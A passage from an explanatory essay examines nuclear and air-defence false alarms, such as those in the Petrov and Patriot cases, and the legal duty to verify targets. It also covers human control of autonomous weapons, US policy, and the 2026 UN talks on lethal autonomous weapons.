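The usual reason given for doubting the warning is that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting. This is a good argument. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in 10,000, and the radar detects 99.9 percent of attacks and gives a false warning on one day in 1,000. After a warning, the chance of a real attack is about 9 percent. If Khrushchev's presence in New York lowers the initial chance to one in a million, the chance after a warning is only 0.1 percent. It isn't clear how much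 this argument influenced the officers on duty and how much later writers have emphasized it.

### Five missiles in 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Oko, a Soviet satellite system that detected the heat of rocket engines, reported an American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, later told the BBC about a big, backlit red screen with the word "launch" on it. The reported number of missiles rose to five, but Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the system misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

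The politics of the moment made an attack more believable than in 1960. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) recounts that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and that the country was on alert for retaliation. But the system reported only five missiles, and Petrov later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve far more. He also didn't fully trust the new system. American planners reasoned similarly about their own warning satellites. According to the National Security Archive, these gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and could help to tell a test from an attack by the number and paths of the missiles.

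Soviet ground radars detected no missiles, but a ground radar can't detect a missile that is still below its horizon, so this meant little in the first minutes and much more later. Petrov seems to have made his report before the radars could have settled the question, although many retellings present them as the decisive check. He put the odds that the alarm was real at about even, whereas some retellings have him confidently disbelieving it. He controlled no missiles, and other people would still have had to decide whether to launch, so the popular claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is overstated. Most of what the public knows about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years afterwards.

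### Time and the cost of waiting

| Case | What the sensor received | What the system reported | Checks | Time to decide | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | A descending aircraft | Anti-radiation missile | IFF with faults at both ends; relayed radio | About a minute | Fired |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Interference | Ballistic missile | Launchers on standby | Probably a few minutes at most | Readied the launchers, and one fired |
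| F/A-18, 2024 | Aircraft returning to their carrier | No friendly identity | IFF, Link 16 and radar, all degraded; voice radio | Unclear | Fired twice |
| Thule, 1960 | Echoes from the moon | Large missile attack | Khrushchev's visit; waiting | Probably under half an hour | Held back |
| Oko, 1983 | Probably sunlight on clouds | Five missiles | Number of missiles; ground radars, later | Probably under half an hour | Reported a false alarm |

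A second sensor, which engineers often recommend, helped surprisingly little at the moment of decision in these cases. In 2003 the lack of an IFF reply from the Tornado supported the wrong classification, and in 2024 the crew's other sources were failing at the same time as IFF. In 1983 the second sensor could provide useful information only after Petrov had given his judgment.

The time available and the danger of waiting made more difference. If the Patriot crew had waited a minute and the missile had been real, it could have killed them. They could have switched off their transmitter so that the missile had no signal to follow, but that would have left the troops they protected without cover. An officer at a nuclear warning centre who waited ten minutes lost part of the time for a response, but a mistaken response could have started a war. Even if the Patriot crew had been as sceptical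 as Petrov, they might still have been right to fire at a symbol that had an even chance of being a real missile.

Judging a report by its plausibility can also lead people to reject a true one. On the morning of 7 December 1941, radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of aircraft, and an officer who was expecting American bombers told them not to worry. The aircraft were on their way to attack Pearl Harbor. An enemy might also begin an attack with only five missiles because it knows that so few would look like a false alarm.

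### Kuwait and Minab, 2026

At least one incident in the war with Iran that began in February 2026 may belong with the Patriot shootings. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* asks whether the aircraft's IFF failed or whether the crew or software at the receiving end failed to recognise it. Without an answer, we can't tell whether a symbol was false, let alone whether AI made it so. The article also questions the fog of war as an excuse when leading militaries operate billion-dollar technologies. That seems too harsh, since mundane faults such as a failed power supply and an unreported IFF problem defeated expensive equipment in 2003 and 2024.

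A strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed about 120 children. In press reports cited by O'Connor in Newsweek, US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven platform helped manage targets in the war, replies that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026.

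These accounts don't establish what evidence the target marker for the school was based on, when anyone had last checked it, or whether software had proposed it. If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, the marker may have been in the intended place. The error would then resemble a coasting track, which keeps its old label after new evidence stops arriving. An image detector that correctly drew a box around the building would not have revealed that children now used it. Palantir's denial is compatible with this, because software can work as designed and still display an old record as if it were current. Neither the denial nor the officials' accounts settle the matter, because the accounts are anonymous or second-hand and Palantir has an interest in clearing its product.

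### The cases nobody publishes

Public cases can overstate how often crews believe false symbols, because fatal accidents lead to inquiries, while crews that ignore a false symbol rarely write a report that anyone outside the unit will read. Suppose crews see 1,000 false symbols, reject 990 and fire on ten. If all ten shootings but only two of the rejections become public, a reader will find 12 cases and conclude that crews believe false symbols 83 percent of the time, when the true figure is 1 percent.

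A few averted errors have become public, usually by accident. The public knows about the third jet that the Gettysburg targeted because the Navy was investigating the other two. In February 2024 a German warship mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 drone, which survived because of a technical fault, according to Business Insider. Hawley mentions anecdotes of near-shootings by Patriot crews in 1991 but gives no count. Correct engagements are nearly as hard to count. Houthi forces tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times before the Gettysburg's mistake, but the Navy has not published how often its crews identified a contact correctly or held fire on a friendly one.

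The historical record contains only nuclear false alarms that somebody rejected, because if leaders had believed one and launched their missiles, few people might have survived to study it. Petrov's case was therefore selected because he disbelieved the warning, while the Patriot cases were selected because the crews fired. The time available and the consequences of waiting are plausible explanations for why they responded differently, but five cases selected like this can't prove it.

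The Defense Science Board's figures for 2003 are unusual because they include the successes and the number of friendly flights. They omit the false missile symbols that Patriot crews saw and did not fire at, so the share of false missile symbols that led to a shooting is unknown. It would be 100% if crews held fire on none of them and 1% if they held fire on 198.

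## What law and policy ask of a person who sees only symbols

The laws of war judge attackers by the effort they made to identify the target and by what they could reasonably have believed at the time. If an officer makes a proper check and is still honestly misled by a false symbol, the attack can therefore be lawful even if it kills civilians. It is hard to settle what counts as a proper check when the only evidence is a track.

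### The duties and the states they bind

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main duties. Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Article 50 requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects, but only for those normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. This presumption suits a known school that may have soldiers inside better than a radar track, where the doubt is whether the object is an airliner at all. Article 50 arguably still protects the people who may be aboard.

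More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Britain, Germany, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Iran and Israel have not, so the Protocol bound neither side when the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, and it doesn't bind the parties to the 2026 war with Iran. Many of the same rules still apply to them through customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign a treaty. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the duty to verify is one of these customary rules. The presumption of civilian status is more contested. The United States long denied that it was part of customary law, but in July 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

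Article 49 limits most of these treaty rules to attacks that may affect civilians on land, which complicates how they apply to ships and air-defence units. For fighting at sea or in the air, a separate paragraph of Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. In its 1987 commentary, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) interprets this phrase as slightly less demanding than "everything feasible".

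None of these rules protects a force's own aircraft. The Patriot shootings of 2003 fell under rules of engagement and military discipline instead, although the crews faced the same problem of checking whether a symbol was correct.

### What verifying a track involves

Sari divides verification into four tasks, each of which has gone wrong in one of the cases above.

| Task | What it can involve | A failure |
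|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Radar, IFF, radio calls, flight schedules | The Vincennes crew didn't connect the track to Flight 655 in the timetable |
| Assess its reliability | Age of the last detection, known faults | The Gettysburg's new watch didn't know that IFF was dropping replies |
| Decide the legal category | Whether the object is a military objective | The Kabul strike cell took a civilian's car for a car bomb |
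| Confirm that the information is about this object | Whether track, reply and label belong together | The Vincennes crew attached a reply from near the runway to the airliner |

A symbol shows only the result of whatever part of this work the software and other people have done. The duty also concerns the particular object under attack. Sari points out that knowing rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish that a sensor has found a launcher rather than a lorry.

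"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the risk to the attacker's own forces and the shortage of reconnaissance. The states that negotiated the Protocol rejected an absolute duty to "ensure" correct identification, and Britain called such a duty unrealistic. An officer with 90 seconds therefore has to do less than a strike cell with eight hours. But a quick check remains feasible even under pressure. On the Vincennes, a glance at a text display would have shown that the airliner was climbing.

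What is feasible for an operator also depends on how the console was designed. If it can't show when the radar last detected an object, the operator can't check. Sari cites an argument that states must develop the ability to gather information, in proportion to their resources. If that is right, a navy could fall short of its duties by buying a display that omits evidence its computers already hold, even if every officer does everything possible with that display.

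### How much doubt is too much

States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful, and Sari lists the range of positions. The ICRC's commentary calls for more information even if there is only "slight doubt", a standard many lawyers reject as unrealistic. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only where doubt is "substantial". The United States requires an honest belief held in good faith, which excludes "mere speculation".

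The imaginary track 4107, with a 55 percent chance of being hostile, passes Norway's test if a hostile aircraft is a lawful target, but 55 percent would be hard to call reasonable certainty. The officer can't apply either test from the screen, which shows the same red diamond at 55 and at 99 percent. A system that accounts for how harmful each kind of mistake would be may recommend "hostile" at 10 percent, as in the earlier example, and an officer who fired on that recommendation alone would fail Norway's test.

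Sari thinks a fixed threshold is a mistake, and that the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the danger of misidentification. This is sensible for a ship that may be hit within seconds, but it depends heavily on how well people judge the advantage and the danger. If they underrate the harm of shooting down an airliner, a flexible standard can justify almost any shot.

Verification also has to continue until the attack. Danish and Norwegian manuals both require intelligence on a target to stay current after the target is put on an approved list. Norway's also requires soldiers to identify a person again after losing sight of him or her. A coasting track is a close equivalent, since the radar has lost the aircraft but the label remains. The same duty would matter at Minab if reports that the intelligence about the school was outdated are right.

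### Why air and naval defence came first

Navies have let machines infer targets for more than 40 years. The US Navy has used the Phalanx gun since 1980, and more than 20 other states later adopted it. It searches for, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without operator input during the engagement. Sari explains that states have used such systems mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in settings where civilians are mostly absent. States also use them because a missile at 300 metres per second covers its last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, which is too little time for anyone to study a picture. Hardly anything civilian flies straight at a warship, just above the waves, at that speed, so the measurements alone are good evidence.

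That justification weakens with distance. The Vincennes first detected Flight 655 at 47 nautical miles, under a civil airway, at a speed and height that fitted both an airliner and a fighter. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, but the two governments settled in 1996, so no court ruled on whether the crew had done enough to verify the target. Long use of automated air defence shows that states tolerate it, but not that a track is sufficient evidence everywhere.

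When a crew switches Phalanx to automatic, the missile that the system will shoot at may not have been launched yet, so nobody can verify it. According to Sari, the ICRC suggests that the operator must complete verification before activating an autonomous weapon. Sari argues that this is impossible, because the duty to verify concerns a specific object and lasts until the system has found it. This seems right, but it leaves part of a legal check to criteria written years earlier. The crew can still choose a time and place in which almost anything that meets the criteria will be a missile.

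### A target profile is a proxy

In a 2019 discussion paper for the British campaign group Article 36, Richard Moyes calls such criteria a *target profile*, which he defines as the set of conditions, mostly sensor readings, under which a system applies force. The profile stands in for the intended target and never matches it exactly. An anti-personnel mine might explode under more than 10 kilograms, so its profile includes soldiers, small children and many animals. The profile of an anti-vehicle mine that needs 150 kilograms excludes a child on foot but includes a school bus.

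Article 36 would ban systems that can change their own profiles, systems whose profiles people can't effectively understand, and systems that target people. Users of other systems would have to understand the profile and control when, where and for how long the system operates. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. A commander who wants to hit armoured vehicles with it has to know that civilian cars also match its profile.

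Strictly, the concept covers only systems that apply force without a person evaluating the sensor data. But Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile worked in much the same way, and the crew that fired at the Tornado could hardly evaluate the data. It makes sense, then, to extend the concept to cases where a person approves firing on the basis of a symbol.

The requirement that people understand a profile is harder to meet for machine-learned recognition. Anyone can understand what 150 kilograms means, but nobody can list all the pictures that a neural network will label "truck". If understanding requires such a list, the rule bans nearly every image detector. If test results are enough, users have to know how closely the tests resemble the place where they are fighting, and Maven's results in snow show how much that can matter. Realistic tests, combined with tight limits on area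 and duration, seem to be the best available compromise. Moyes acknowledges that narrower profiles also make the system miss more real targets, which for a ship under attack could include an incoming missile.

### Approval in name only

Campaigners and many governments want "meaningful human control" over force, and worry that a person who approves whatever the machine proposes isn't exercising it. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supports treating weapons as autonomous if they need only nominal human input after activation. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) calls for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control.

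The experiments on reliance support the worry, but some students in them did worse than a good classifier because they overruled it. How often people overrule the software is therefore a poor test of control. A better test is whether the person has evidence the software didn't use, enough time to look at it, and the authority to stop the shot.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, object that "control" implies supervising a machine's every step. They propose human command instead, in which a commander sets an intent and limits and trusts the machines, like subordinates, to work out the details. This is a more realistic description of large forces of robots. But a commander can question a subordinate who reports a hostile aircraft, whereas an operator can check the evidence behind a red diamond only if the system's designers kept it. Hepworth and colleagues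 also observe that a system that only merges sensor data into a shared picture still influences decisions, though they add that any information does.

When judging how much control humans have over a launch, it matters whether a sensor relays a measurement or reports an object. Suppose an officer on one ship approves a launch after a lookout recognises a fighter through binoculars, while an officer on another ship approves the same launch from a symbol. Both ships have a human in the loop, but on the second, software has already decided that an object exists, which echoes belong to it and perhaps what it is. An assessment that counts only the humans who approve launches would rate the two ships the same.

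An officer's approval also can't account for what the software leaves out. Article 57 requires attackers to verify the target and to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. If a detector correctly marks a missile launcher but misses four civilians beside it, an officer who works from the marks can verify the launcher and still estimate the civilian harm at zero.

### Whether machine inference is new, and whether it is seeing

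Others think the alarm about autonomy overlooks history and context. An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this definition already covers anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines. They want definitions that don't prejudge whether a system is acceptable, because some uses are more fraught than others. They take no position on which weapons states should permit.

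Lundgren and Wood are right about the history, and the law does look at circumstances. Appeal judges in the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that an object was in military use. But age is a weak defence of a technology. Landmines are among the oldest devices on Lundgren and Wood's list, and most states have banned the anti-personnel kind because their profile can't distinguish a soldier from a child. The context is also changing. Sari expects machine learning to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of target and more surroundings, including some with far more civilians than the sea in front of a Phalanx gun.

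Critical scholars also object that automated vision changes what people count as seeing. The French theorist Paul Virilio argued in *The Vision Machine* (1988) that people would share perception with machines. The film-maker Harun Farocki later used the term "operational images" for pictures that are part of a technical process and that nobody needs to look at. A radar plot fits this description well. An officer who reports seeing a hostile aircraft may have seen only a diamond on a screen, but the report can sound like an eyewitness account by the time it reaches a commander.

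As a legal argument, this objection goes too far if it implies that only human eyes can verify a target. Sari notes that a 1973 commentary on the draft Protocol accepted reconnaissance by technical means. People are also unreliable without software. The USS Mahan's operators, for example, missed aircraft on raw video. A narrower version of the objection is persuasive. Verifying something means testing it against other evidence, and an officer who looks at a symbol and agrees with it has not done that, even if the log records a human check. Denmark's military manual offers a practical remedy. It calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another. Three ships displaying the same shared track would not meet that standard.

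### The US directive and decision support

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every target. Work by Sari and by Lundgren and Wood from the second half of 2026 still cites the version of 25 January 2023. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks by missiles and other equipment are exempt from this approval, which keeps the old exception for air and naval defence.

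The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Software may still find, track, identify and prioritise the candidates without changing the weapon's category. A Patriot battery would therefore count as semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on its operating mode, although the same software classifies the tracks in both.

The directive does require interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and that give clear feedback on the system's status. This could reasonably be read as requiring a console to show that its IFF is faulty. It is less clear that "status" includes the system's confidence level for a single track, which the display remedies discussed earlier would help show.

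Software that only advises people, such as Maven, isn't a weapon under this policy. In 2023 the United States launched a non-binding declaration on military AI that does cover decision support, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. The declaration calls for training that helps users understand a system's limits and reduces automation bias, but it sets no test of whether the training works.

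### The UN talks in 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In March 2026 the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. On 4 September the convention's expert group still adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible agreement. These elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and lethally engage a target without intervention by a human operator.

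EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, examines how far this wording reaches. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which would exclude a weather station that merely sends data to a missile battery. The new phrase is looser. It depends on what a combination is capable of, so it might include any sensor that could supply a target to an autonomous weapon. A radar on one ship that sends tracks to another ship's automatic defences could then need the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. That review would be valuable if it made lawyers examine detection and classification criteria, but Sari finds it unclear whether states intended this.

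Human approval can instead take a system out of the definition. A draft from June 2026 excluded weapons for which personnel determine the specific target or group of targets. Some delegations fear that a person who rubber-stamps the machine's proposals would be enough to exclude a weapon. Sari would treat identification as part of selection and ask which tasks people perform and which they delegate. That approach seems better for operators who see only symbols, because approval then counts as one late task among several.

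The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the July draft's requirements for human judgement and control, realistic testing, and systems whose workings people can predict, trace and explain. It also called for a ban on target profiles that represent people, and for limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This limit would reduce errors from outdated information, such as attacking a bus that carried soldiers in the morning but may be civilian again by the afternoon. It can't correct a wrong classification, though. The Vincennes crew believed they were firing at an F-14, which is military by nature.

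Human Rights Watch judged the September text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, though it didn't reflect all the progress made (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, and its review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. The expert group will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding.
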